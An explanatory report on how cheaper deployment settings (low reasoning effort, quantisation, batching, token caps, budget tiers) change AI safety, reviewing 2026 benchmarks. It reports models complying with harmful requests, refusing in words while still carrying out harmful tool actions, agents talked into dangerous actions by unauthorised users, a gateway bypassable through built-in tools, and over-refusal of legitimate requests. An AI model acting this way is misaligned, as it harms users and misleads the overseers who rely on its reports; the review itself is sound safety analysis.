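# Minimum safety standards for AI deployment configurations, and whether they should apply at every price

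## What is a deployment configuration, and what would a minimum standard for it mean?

Companies that develop large AI models often sell the same model in several forms. It may run in a free chat app, in a paid plan, on a cloud company's servers, or behind an application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send it requests. These forms differ in price, and can also differ in how much computation goes into an answer, which filters check it and who watches for abuse. A *deployment configuration* is a model together with the settings, numerical precision, instructions, filters, monitoring, tools, access rules and host that determine how it runs for a user. A minimum safety standard, or *safety floor*, is a level of safety that every configuration in its scope must meet before a company may offer it. People disagree about whether such a floor should exist and whether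 it should apply to services that are free or much cheaper than others.

A model is only one part of what a customer uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A configuration is narrower than a system. One system can have many configurations, because each change of setting makes a new one.

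### One request, from start to finish

In an invented case, a furniture shop runs a help assistant on its website. One company developed the model, a second hosts it, and the shop is the business customer. A buyer writes that her table arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

The shop's software has to send her message to a particular model. OpenAI's developer guide recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, GPT-6.1 Terra for lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna for the lowest cost and delay. The shop could also use a router, a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed systems by cost and risk together, points out that a router is also a safety policy, since it determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets. A demand for a refund may be as easy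 to answer in good English as a question about opening hours, but a refund also moves money.

A model is a file of billions of numbers, and the host decides how precisely to store each one. Storing them at lower precision, known as *quantisation*, makes the model faster and cheaper to run. A model with 70 billion numbers fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The buyer can't see which precision the host uses. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a comparison of models on accuracy, speed and memory use, presents its results as specific to an "operating point", meaning one set of models, tests, prompts, hardware and precision. Changing the style of prompt changed the models' ranking, so a score from one operating point is a poor guide to another. The comparison measured performance, so it doesn't show whether safety shifts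 in the same way.

Before the model reads the buyer's message, it receives text that other people wrote. The shop might have told it to discuss only orders and never to promise more than $200. The company behind the model also has rules. OpenAI publishes its own as the Model Spec, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives OpenAI the most authority, followed by the developer (the firm that builds on the model, here the shop) and then the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither shop nor buyer can override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user with a bomb. Avoiding abuse is a default, so the model will generally make fun of a user who asks it to. The Spec is partly a target, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match it.

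The model then starts to generate text, and the charges begin. Models read and write in *tokens*, chunks of text that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and providers commonly charge by the million tokens. A reasoning model also produces tokens that the user never sees, in which it works through the problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives an example in which a request of 75 tokens led to 1,186 tokens of output, 1,024 of which were hidden reasoning. The customer pays the output rate for all 1,186, so hidden reasoning makes up about 86 percent of the output charge in that example.

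This makes *reasoning effort*, the setting that controls how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers or acts, an obvious place to save money. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". The shop can choose a level for each request and, with some models, change it partway through a conversation, as LangChain's *reasoning effort* page explains. The shop can also cap the total number of tokens. If the hidden reasoning uses up the cap, the response stops, possibly before the first visible word, and the shop still pays.

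So far the assistant can only write. To refund the buyer, it needs a tool, which is software the model can call, such as the shop's payment system. Abbas and colleagues would let the assistant draft an explanation of the refund but require a separate check to approve the payment. An assistant with the same model, instructions and price, but with direct access to the payment system, could pay thousands of dollars to anyone who talked it into it.

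An input filter examines the buyer's message before the model processes it, and an output filter examines the answer before she reads it. A filter may itself be a model, in which case it uses computation too. Monitoring covers a longer period, so it can detect an account that splits a forbidden task into a hundred harmless-looking requests, none of which would trigger a filter. If the host finds misuse, it might warn the shop, restrict the account or close it. OpenAI counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that matter beyond the model's own behaviour.

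A deployment configuration can change during the day. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system close to its resource limit may respond to heavy traffic by cutting the text that the model takes into account, or by switching off the verifier, the component that checks answers. This is an engineering argument, and they report no measurements of how often it happens. If it does happen, a test run at a quiet time covers a different configuration from the one people use at busy times.

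### Who can change which part

The table below shows who usually controls what for a hosted model. Contracts vary, and when the developer hosts its own model, the first two columns describe the same company.

| Part | Model developer | Host | Business customer | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Decides what to release, and on what terms | Decides which models to serve | Picks one for each request | Only if the app has a menu |
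| Precision | May release several versions | Sets it | Only by choosing another offer or host | No control |
| Instructions | Sets the rules that others cannot override | Can add its own | Writes the app's instructions | Writes the message, can change some defaults |
| Reasoning effort | Fixes the possible levels | Can restrict them | Sets the level | Only if the app allows it |
| Tools | Trains the model to use them | May supply some | Connects them and grants permissions | May approve single actions |
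| Filters | Can supply them | Runs them | Can add more, or remove some if the contract allows | No control |
| Monitoring and response | Needs access to the traffic or reports from the host | Watches accounts, can close them | Watches its own app, can block users | Can report problems |

These boundaries are not always strict. Doubleword, which hosts other developers' models, notes on its *Reasoning effort* page that Qwen models accept a short typed command about thinking inside the prompt. A shop that passes its visitors' text directly to such a model may be letting them change a setting it meant to control.

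The host controls much more of the configuration when the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control. Whoever runs the copy can drop the filters, skip the monitoring and retrain the model to refuse less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and puts the models between 3 and 12 months behind the most advanced closed ones. It also finds that responsibility for AI agents, which act through tools, is spread over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can guarantee safety alone. A minimum standard for configurations therefore has to name who is responsible for the finished combination,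 because the firm that sells it may not have chosen its weakest part.

### A minimum for every configuration

OpenAI's newer models have an ordinary mode and a "pro" mode, which the customer sets separately from reasoning effort. Three models, seven levels of effort and two modes would make 42 combinations, but the true number is lower because some models don't support every level. This count doesn't include the different instructions the shop could write or the tools it could connect.

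A standard for the model alone avoids this multiplication because it requires testing under only one group of settings. But the result can mislead. A model that passed may be sold with direct access to the payment system and no filter, while one that failed might be acceptable with a good filter and no tools. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise describes the model and not the entire product.

Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* takes some account of a model's configuration as well as the model itself. It lists "baseline" practices, as suggested minimums, for each combination of three types of model and four types of release. A downloadable model therefore gets a different list from one behind an API. But the same API model gets one list whether it runs at low or high effort, and most of the entries are procedures, such as testing for harmful outputs before release.

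An average over a provider's products is also a weaker standard than a floor. A floor could take several forms, and a limit on failures is the easiest to write down. A *serious failure* is an output or action that crosses a harm threshold the testers defined beforehand. Let p be the chance of a serious failure per request in a given configuration, and let ε be the highest chance the rule permits. A floor requires p ≤ ε in every configuration. An average standard requires only that the average of p, weighted by each configuration's share of requests, be at most ε. The provider can then offset a poor service with a good one. The average also changes when customers switch between the two, even if neither service has changed.

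Abbas and colleagues come close to a minimum standard in how they treat severe harm. They count failures with a defensible money value, such as a refund issued in error, as costs that an operator may trade against benefits. For failures such as a severe clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, they instead set separate ceilings that no amount of benefit can justify exceeding. But each ceiling limits the probability of failure per request across all of a system's traffic. A system that sends a tenth of its requests down a weak path could therefore meet the ceiling if the other nine tenths fail rarely enough to keep the average low. A minimum standard for every configuration would test the weak path separately.

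### Three meanings of "regardless of price"

Saying that a rule applies regardless of price could mean any of three things. The rule may be *price-neutral*, meaning that the required level of safety does not depend on what the customer pays, even if that is nothing. It may be *cost-blind*, meaning that the expense of compliance does not excuse a provider from meeting it. Or it may cover free services and downloadable models too. A rule can have any one of these properties without the other two, as three invented examples show.

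- **Price-neutral only.** One limit on serious failures binds all hosted services, from free chat apps to the most expensive plan. A provider that proves it cannot afford to comply gets a two-year exemption, and downloadable models are outside the rule.
- **Cost-blind only.** Services that charge more than $5 per million tokens must meet a strict limit, and cheaper paid services a looser one. Free services and downloadable models have no limit. No provider that the rule covers may plead expense.
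- **Coverage only.** Every system must meet some limit, including free apps and downloadable models. The limit for free systems is looser than for paid ones, and any provider may ask for relief on grounds of cost.

Free models and downloadable models need separate treatment, because a free chat app can be entirely closed and an open release, under Partnership on AI's definition, can be free or commercially licensed. The company behind a free app can also fix it after launch, whereas Partnership on AI notes that the original developer of an openly released model effectively cannot shut down what others build with the weights. A rule that covers downloadable models must therefore bind the developer before release, whoever runs a copy later, or both. Exempting free hosted services would make the rule depend on price, while exempting all downloadable models, paid or unpaid, would keep it price-neutral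 but leave a gap in its coverage.

A price-neutral rule can still be stricter for some systems than for others. Abbas and colleagues would tolerate moderate failure in a research assistant whose users can check its sources, but almost none in a hospital assistant that might make a severe clinical error. The rule could set similar tolerances, or become stricter as the harm a system can do increases (a *capability-scaled floor*), regardless of price.

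### An invented provider

One invented provider will serve as the running example. It sells two services, Standard and Economy, and all its figures are assumptions.

| | Standard | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Requests per day | 5 million | 50 million |
| Serious failures per million requests | 2 | 6 |

If the provider charges the same rate for input and output tokens, the 1,261-token exchange in OpenAI's sample count would cost about 1.3 cents on Standard and 0.13 cents on Economy. The failure figures are per request, so long and short answers count equally. The same harm line applies to both services.

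## Does the same model become less safe when it is run more cheaply?

The invented provider's Economy service has three times as many serious failures per request as Standard. If both services run the same model with the same filters and tools, the difference must come from the settings that make Economy cheap. These include how long the model thinks, how precisely the host stores the model's numbers, how many requests the host processes at once and how much text the model may produce. Researchers have tested all four. Some cheaper settings made a model comply with more harmful requests, some made it refuse more, and several made no measurable difference.

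Most of these studies measure refusal, and they test the model without the filters and monitoring that a real service might add. A setting can also change how often the model refuses legitimate requests, which is called *over-refusal*. A model that gives fewer harmful answers may simply refuse more requests of every kind.

### Reasoning effort

Lower effort saves money because the customer pays for hidden reasoning. It could also make a model less safe, if the model needs that reasoning to recognize that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 harmful requests. One version stated the request plainly. In three others, the model had to infer the purpose from information spread through a text of up to 64,000 tokens. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fulfilling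 the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. Confused or half-finished answers therefore counted as safe, as did refusals.

The 15 models averaged 95 to 100 percent safe responses on explicit requests, depending on the length of the surrounding text. On inferred requests, the average fell from 55 percent with no surrounding text to 42 percent with 64,000 tokens of it. Fu and colleagues then tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the inferred requests at different effort settings.

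| Safe responses, gpt-oss-120b | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrounding text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| Reported average over three lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

The low-effort average of 27.0 percent doesn't match the scores in its column. Even a score of zero at the third length, 16,000 tokens, would give an average of 28 percent. Either one of the figures is wrong or the average uses unequal weights. Fu and colleagues report a rise at every length, so the direction is not in doubt, but the jump from 27.0 to 64.6 percent may be overstated.

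They also read the reasoning of a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, at 16,000 tokens. Its safe responses rose from 7 percent at low effort to 60 at medium and 76 at high. At low effort it pieced the request together without recognising it as harmful in 73 percent of cases, against 13 percent at high effort. Cases in which it gave a warning and then helped anyway fell only from 20 to 10 percent. The extra thinking seems to have helped mainly with noticing the harm, though this is a correlation in the model's written reasoning. The gains also shrank as the reasoning grew longer. Moving from low to medium effort added about 1,600 characters of reasoning and raised the share of safe responses by 53 percentage points, while moving from medium to high added about 1,900 characters and raised it by 16.

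*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is more sceptical that thinking makes models safer. The researchers gave four open-weight reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first thinking token, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier identified which was which 84 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled eight answers from that point, the answers mostly agreed with one another.

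Many harmful requests are obvious from the start, so thinking can still be useful even if the result can be predicted early. A more direct test compared answers with thinking on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each mode. The majority result was the same in both modes for between 70 and 97 percent of prompts. With thinking on, gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more, while Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. For those three models, turning thinking off would save money and reduce harmful answers, but it would also turn away more legitimate users.

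This makes the result from Fu and colleagues look narrower. Both models whose effort they varied belong to the gpt-oss family, and gpt-oss-20b was the exception among the four models that Ri and colleagues tested. The two studies also used different requests, and thinking probably helps more when the harmful purpose is hidden. Ri and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, so their results don't show what happens between low and high effort. Low effort is a demonstrated risk for one family of models on one kind of request. In other families, it could make models more or less safe.

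Thinking also takes time, which matters when a model controls something that moves. In *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight models that can process images, including GPT-6 Astra, navigated a simulated city where pedestrians and vehicles kept moving while the model thought. On 36 crowded routes, raising effort above the provider's default increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode. The share of episodes that ended at the destination hardly changed (94.1 and 94.8 percent).

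Collisions while the agent was acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per episode, so its decisions may have become a little safer. But collisions while it was still thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1 per episode. One model, Claude Fable, took 5.8 seconds per response at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at the higher setting.

The agents had no separate fast controller that could step out of the way, so a robot with one might do much better. The averages also compare the default with a more expensive setting, so they don't show what happens when a customer chooses a setting cheaper than the default. They do show that more effort is not always safer.

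### Quantisation

Quantisation speeds up a model by rounding its parameters (the numbers that make up the model), which changes each one slightly. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, measured the speed gain on one processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. It produced about 31 tokens per second at 16 bits per parameter and 45 at 8 bits. A provider that checks only whether the quantised model still answers general questions well could miss a change in what it refuses.

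Earlier tests found that quantisation made models considerably less safe. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) quantised two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and measured the share of harmful requests each fulfilled. With AWQ, a common quantisation method, Llama's share rose from 29.8 percent to 42.4 percent at 4 bits and to 39.1 percent at 8 bits. Gemma's rose from 9.4 to 17.9 percent at 4 bits. Scores for general usefulness fell only slightly.

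Chen and colleagues also list a rate of 0.3 percent for the original Llama, but this isn't a fair baseline for the 42.4 percent because they measured it under different sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. At full precision, changing the sampling and test procedure raised Llama's rate from 0.3 to 29.8 percent, a larger increase than quantisation caused. Three other methods in their study also retrain the model on example data, so those results don't isolate the effect of rounding.

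In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested five quantisation methods, two at 4 bits and three at 8, on the same Gemma model and two newer models, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that quantisation consistently degrades fairness and safety, but the results in their tables are more mixed. On English prompts from MultiJail, a set of harmful instructions in several languages, the share of safe responses changed by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case except Llama-3.1-8B's two 4-bit versions, where it fell by 2.6 and 4.6 points.

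The safe share fell further in other languages. GPTQ, one of the 4-bit methods, lowered it in Korean by about 7 to 8 points in all three models. In Arabic, GPTQ lowered it from 31.9 to 15.3 percent for Llama and from 81.4 to 72.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. The 8-bit methods mostly changed these figures by less than 3 points, and the largest fall was 5.4 points. A lower safe share doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because Al Hakim and colleagues put irrelevant and nonsensical replies in a separate category. A model that became worse at Korean would also have a lower safe share.

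Automatic scores can be very misleading. In one extreme case, an 8-bit method broke Gemma so badly that it produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet two classifiers reported a 100 percent success rate for harmful requests. The researchers left this combination of method and model out of their later analysis.

The fairness tests measured differences in how the models treated demographic groups, for example when classifying comments as toxic or answering questions that invite a stereotype. Most changes were small, and Qwen improved under all five methods on one measure of stereotyping.

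Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by identifying the parameters that mattered most to fairness and safety and keeping 60 percent of all parameters at 16 bits. Llama's share of safe responses in Korean rose to 66.1 percent, compared with 9.6 percent with ordinary 4-bit AWQ and 15.2 percent for the original model, so the method evidently did more than preserve the original behaviour. It also lost most of the saving from quantization, because with the remaining parameters at 4 bits, the model averages 11.2 bits per parameter.

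### Is there anything special about rounding?

Any disturbance of a model's parameters might weaken its refusals, whether or not quantisation caused it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The quantised model is W + E, where W is the original parameters and E is the errors that 4-bit rounding adds. Kaya also built models of the form W + aE, where an a of −1 reverses every error and an a of ½ or 2 halves or doubles them. Six further models had disturbances of the same size as E in a different pattern, three with the errors shuffled and three with random noise. If only size mattered, these six should shift in the same direction as the real 4-bit model.

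The first main test, a stress test with 562 harmful requests, measured how often a model continued with harmful content after being given a compliant opening to its reply. The second used 400 adversarial prompts, and the model wrote its own opening. Another model judged the responses. The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of harmful or compliant responses relative to the 16-bit original.

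| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, stress test | Llama-3.2-3B, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random patterns | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The default 4-bit version made Qwen2.5-3B less safe and Llama-3.2-3B more likely to refuse requests. Qwen's compliance with harmful requests rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2.8 to 9.8 points for the increase. Llama's fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent, with an interval of 6.2 to 14.0 points for the decrease. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the legitimate requests written in a similar style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

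The random patterns averaged close to zero, and the shifts grew roughly in line with the size of the real errors. Kaya concludes that the changes depend on the particular errors, not just their size. This is convincing for Qwen and a little less so for Llama. The reversed errors did not produce a statistically significant shift in either model. In Llama, the three shuffled versions, taken alone, averaged about half the real drop, so part of that drop may come from the general structure of the errors.

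Ordinary quality checks would probably miss some of these changes. When the errors were halved, Llama was still 5.8 points less compliant, but its predictions of ordinary text had hardly changed. The 4-bit format that damaged those predictions the most did not change Qwen's behaviour in the stress test. Two versions with the same number of bits can also differ, as the AWQ results for Llama show. Kaya cites an earlier audit in which some quantised versions changed refusal by up to 57 points, but no version in the Q4_K_M format changed it by more than 3.

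Even the 8-bit versions in the experiment changed the judged label of 3 to 10 percent of stress-test replies, in both directions, but the overall rate did not change significantly. In any test of this kind, a few prompts that a model refused before quantisation and answers afterwards are therefore weak evidence of harm. A tester has to compare overall rates on the same prompts and include a control version that should not change the results.

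The size of Qwen's shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya labelled a sample of replies by hand and found an increase of 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4, compared with 6.2 from the automated judge. Kaya was the only person labelling, and many replies were cut off at a 128-token limit, which led to disagreements between Kaya's labels and the judge's. Kaya specified the tests before collecting the data for them, though in a private repository. The models are small, and all used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token, whereas deployed services usually sample at random.

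### Batching

A host can process several users' requests in one pass through the model, called *batching*, to spread the cost of the hardware over more customers. Batching can unintentionally affect the answers because computers round as they add. The same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the size of a batch can change that order. If a model is almost evenly balanced between refusing and complying, that small difference could determine which it does.

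Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran the same prompt under different batch conditions and compared the results. Kadadekar paired each safety comparison with one on general knowledge or reasoning, since a tester could otherwise mistake ordinary variation for a loss of safety.

In the first experiment, with three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and 31,410 scored responses, safety labels changed in 0.51 percent of cases and capability labels in 0.14 percent. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The rest were mistakes by the scoring program, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 percent, a rough figure because he was the only reviewer.

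A larger experiment with 15 models found no general tendency for safety to change more than capability. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39 percent across models. Changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81. Automatic scoring produced these numbers, and the manual check in the first experiment suggests that many of the changes may not be real. The type of safety training a model had received did not help to predict its rate. How often batching changed the model's output at all was a better predictor.

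Kadadekar also tested whether it matters whose requests share a batch. He found no overall effect, but the experiment could detect only differences of 4.7 points or more, and he could confirm that requests had run together in only 22 percent of cases. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers, a pattern that deserves another test with more data.

A setting that makes calculations independent of batch size can prevent batching from changing labels. Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases on the same hardware, first with standard software and then with this setting. Twenty-two labels changed with the standard software and none with the setting. This supports the rounding explanation for the small models and the one software system he used. He reports that quantisation had much larger effects than batching in related experiments on the same system, and recommends testing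 quantisation first.

### A token limit and quantisation together

A provider may cut costs in several ways at once, such as by shortening a model's reasoning and lowering its numerical precision. Balaji and colleagues studied reasoning models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which they trained both to refuse harmful requests and to keep their reasoning to a requested length. They tested lengths between 512 and 3,600 tokens and precisions of 16, 8 and 4 bits. Another model scored the responses to 60 adversarial harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

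Safety improved with longer reasoning at every precision. At 512 tokens, moving to 4 bits cut safe responses from 24 of 60 requests (40 percent) to 6 (10 percent). The 8-bit versions lost only 3 to 7 percent. Balaji and colleagues gave each model one attempt per request, so the 4-bit drop is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is unreliable. The drop was also measured in models whose safety was already poor at 16 bits.

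A quantised model produces tokens faster, so it may be able to make up for lost precision by thinking longer. This didn't help the smaller model enough. Its 8-bit version needed 2,048 tokens and 19.1 seconds to come within 1.4 points of the safety score that the 16-bit version reached with 1,024 tokens in 14.9 seconds. The larger model's 8-bit version came within 2 points of its 16-bit version's score in less time.

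These models had learned to fit their reasoning into the requested length. A hard cap, as in the furniture shop's case, just stops the output and may cut off a harmful answer before it becomes useful. A test that counts such answers as safe would make the model look safer only because it ran out of space. When Kaya tripled the output limit for a subset of prompts, the main shifts did not shrink, so truncation probably didn't cause them.

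### Which settings need their own safety tests?

Every 4-bit version of a model needs a safety comparison with the original. Approval for one 4-bit format can't cover another, because neither the number of bits nor a general quality score predicted which versions would change. A shorter comparison may be enough at 8 bits, where most changes were small, although Chen and colleagues did find an increase in harmful answers. The shorter comparison should still include languages other than English, given the results for Arabic.

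Each level of reasoning effort offered, including no reasoning, also needs a test. The test should include requests whose harm the model has to infer, since these showed the largest effects, as well as plainly worded harmful requests. It should also include legitimate requests, to catch a model that seems safer only because it refuses more often. If the model controls a machine, the test has to run in real time.

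A small paired check on the exact software and hardware in use is usually enough to test batching, with a fuller test if the outputs are unstable. A provider could also use batch-independent calculations, if it can accept any loss of speed. Token limits are best tested together with the precision and effort level that customers will get.

None of the quantisation or token-limit experiments used a model larger than 8 billion parameters, and Kadadekar warns against applying the batching results to very large models. Larger models may be steadier, as they behaved more consistently across quantisation methods in earlier work cited by Al Hakim and colleagues. The experiments also can't detect changes smaller than a few percentage points. The invented provider's two services differ by four failures per million requests, which would take far larger samples to detect.

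The evidence doesn't support testing only a provider's cheapest configuration and assuming that the more expensive ones are safer, because the least safe configuration could be at any price. Llama-3.2-3B complied less at 4 bits than at 16, three of four reasoning models tended to refuse more with thinking off, and the simulated agents had fewer collisions at the default effort than at a higher one.

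## Do cheaper models and plans get the same safeguards?

Customers who want to pay less usually choose a smaller or older model, another developer's model, or a free plan, rather than lowering the settings on an expensive model. Their requests may then be handled by a model with different safety training and different filters. Three 2026 benchmarks compare how models from different price or product tiers behave. The safeguards around those models are harder to compare, because most of the information comes from the developers' own policies.

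### Harmful actions by price

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 21 ordinary office tools and asked them to do things that were plainly wrong. One request was for a hiring filter that showed only men. The researchers wrote 108 such requests and varied the language, the social pressure on the model and the instructions it received, which made 6,480 trials per model. Another AI model judged whether the tool calls carried out the harm. On a sample of 83 cases, it agreed with one of the researchers 89 percent of the time.

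The researchers judged actions separately from words, because a model can refuse a request in its reply and still carry it out. This happened in 8.57 percent of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call. A test based only on the replies could count those cases as safe.

They then sorted the models by price per million tokens, giving output three times the weight of input.

| Tier | Price | Models | Median rate of harmful actions | Range |
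|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | up to $0.28 | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39–27.55% |
| Low | $0.32–0.98 | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08–42.28% |
| Mid | $1.14–2.28 | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05–45.99% |
| Premium | above $2.28 | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00–1.50% |

The premium models did best, and even the worst of them had a lower rate of harmful actions than the median budget model. Below the premium tier, a higher price didn't reliably mean a lower rate. The correlation between the ranking by price and the ranking by harmful actions was −0.378, where −1 would mean that every more expensive model had a lower rate and 0 would mean no relationship.

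Each tier has only six to nine models, so a single family can shift a tier's median. Four models from Alibaba's older Qwen3 family had rates between 15 and 46 percent, and all four fell into the two middle tiers. Without them, the median would drop from 4.34 to 1.60 percent in the mid tier and from 6.03 to 0.28 percent in the low tier, which would be almost as good as the premium tier's.

Another difference between the tiers is that all nine budget models are open-weight, while five of the six premium models are closed. Comparing models from the same developer and generation removes some of these differences. The next table makes this comparison, using the prices and rates that Bonás and colleagues recorded and the same weighting of input and output prices.

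| Family | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | mini, $1.30: 6.36% | full size, $6.50: 1.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 (Google) | Flash-Lite, $1.19: 2.31% | Pro, $9.50: 0.00% |
| Sabiá-4 (Maritaca AI) | Sabiazinho-4, $0.65: 6.03% | Sabiá-4, $3.25: 1.22% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 32B, $0.52: 33.41% | 235B, $2.28: 15.34% |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 9B, $0.13: 2.53% | 397B, $2.85: 0.34% |
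| Mistral's recent models | Small, $0.49: 7.99% | Large, $1.25: 8.41% |

In five of the six families, the cheaper model took harmful actions at least twice as often. This is better evidence of a real disadvantage than the comparison of tiers, although six pairs are still few. It doesn't explain the disadvantage, which may arise because developers put less safety training into their small models or because small models are worse at recognising a harmful request. The pattern also has exceptions within families. Qwen3-14B cost about twice as much as Qwen3-32B but took harmful actions more often, at a rate of 46 percent.

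A model's age seems to matter at least as much as its size. Qwen3.5-9B cost about an eighteenth as much as the older Qwen3-235B and took harmful actions at a sixth of the rate. GPT-5-mini, which cost $1.56, had a rate of 0.05 percent, compared with 1.50 percent for the older and more expensive GPT-4.1. A budget plan that runs this year's small model could therefore be safer than one that runs an old flagship.

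The models also took fewer harmful actions when their instructions included a short passage telling them to evaluate requests carefully and refuse harmful ones. They took harmful actions in 2.76 percent of trials with the passage and 13.64 percent without it. A business can add such a passage whatever the model's price, and pay only for a few more input tokens.

### Refusing attacks and choosing tools

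*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a different danger, in which someone without the authority to give an order tries to talk an agent into a dangerous action. It ran 15 models through eight such attacks, five times each. A model received credit for refusing an attack only if it attempted the dangerous action in none of the five runs. This strict measure doesn't give the probability of failure on a single request.

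The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused four of the eight attacks and cost a little under one cent per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused three at about a twentieth of that cost. Claude Fable 5, the second most expensive, refused all eight. Kodathala makes no claim about correlation from so few models, but says that buyers can't choose a safe model by price alone.

His results slightly favor the expensive models. The five that cost the most refused 28 of 40 attacks, or 70 percent, while nine cheaper models that completed the test refused 43 of 72, or 60 percent. Most of that gap comes from Fable 5. Without it, the expensive group's rate would be 62.5 percent. Each model faced only eight attacks, so one more refusal raises a model's score by 12.5 points, and the test can't rule out a modest advantage for expensive models.

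Kodathala also put a gateway between the models and their tools. The gateway checks who sent the latest message and whether that person may perform the action. It took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide and blocked every dangerous call by every model, as expected, since its rules barred these users from the tools the attacks needed. Still, the result shows that a cheap model can have the same protection as an expensive one when the safeguard works outside the model. However, an agent that kept its own built-in tools could bypass the gateway. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 100 to 80 percent.

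Choosing the right tool is a more basic skill. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, hid flawed imitations among an agent's real tools. When they asked GPT-4.1 to convert 5 miles to kilometres, it chose an "advanced" converter described as research-grade instead of the ordinary one. They measured the share of each model's tool use that went to these imitations, averaged over 120 tasks.

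The eight models Anand and Chattaraj tested are labelled frontier, mid-tier or small, which describes a product's position in its developer's range, not its price. The two Anthropic models did best, followed by a Google model, and all three chose imitations less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, a mid-tier model, chose them 31.1 percent of the time, slightly more than the small Qwen3-8B at 29.1 percent. Anand and Chattaraj conclude that tier does not predict safety. The averages were about 8 percent for frontier models, 13 percent for mid-tier models and 33 percent for small ones, which suggests the weaker conclusion that tier was a rough guide with large exceptions.

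One of their examples is also weaker evidence than it looks. Google's mid-tier Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.1 percent and its frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.9 percent, but the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Choosing a useless converter is also a mistake rather than a serious failure, so the test measures reliability more than harm.

### Why price is a poor measure of safety

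Price depends on several things that could affect safety independently. Larger models cost more to run because they need more computation per token. Newer models may have had better safety training. A closed model has one seller, while several hosts can compete to run the same open-weight model, pushing its price down without changing the model. A developer may also charge more because customers will pay it.

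Developers differ greatly in their attention to safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But a company's grade is no substitute for testing its models. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cost $0.39 per million tokens, took harmful actions in only 0.28 percent of the trials by Bonás and colleagues, a lower rate than GPT-4.1's.

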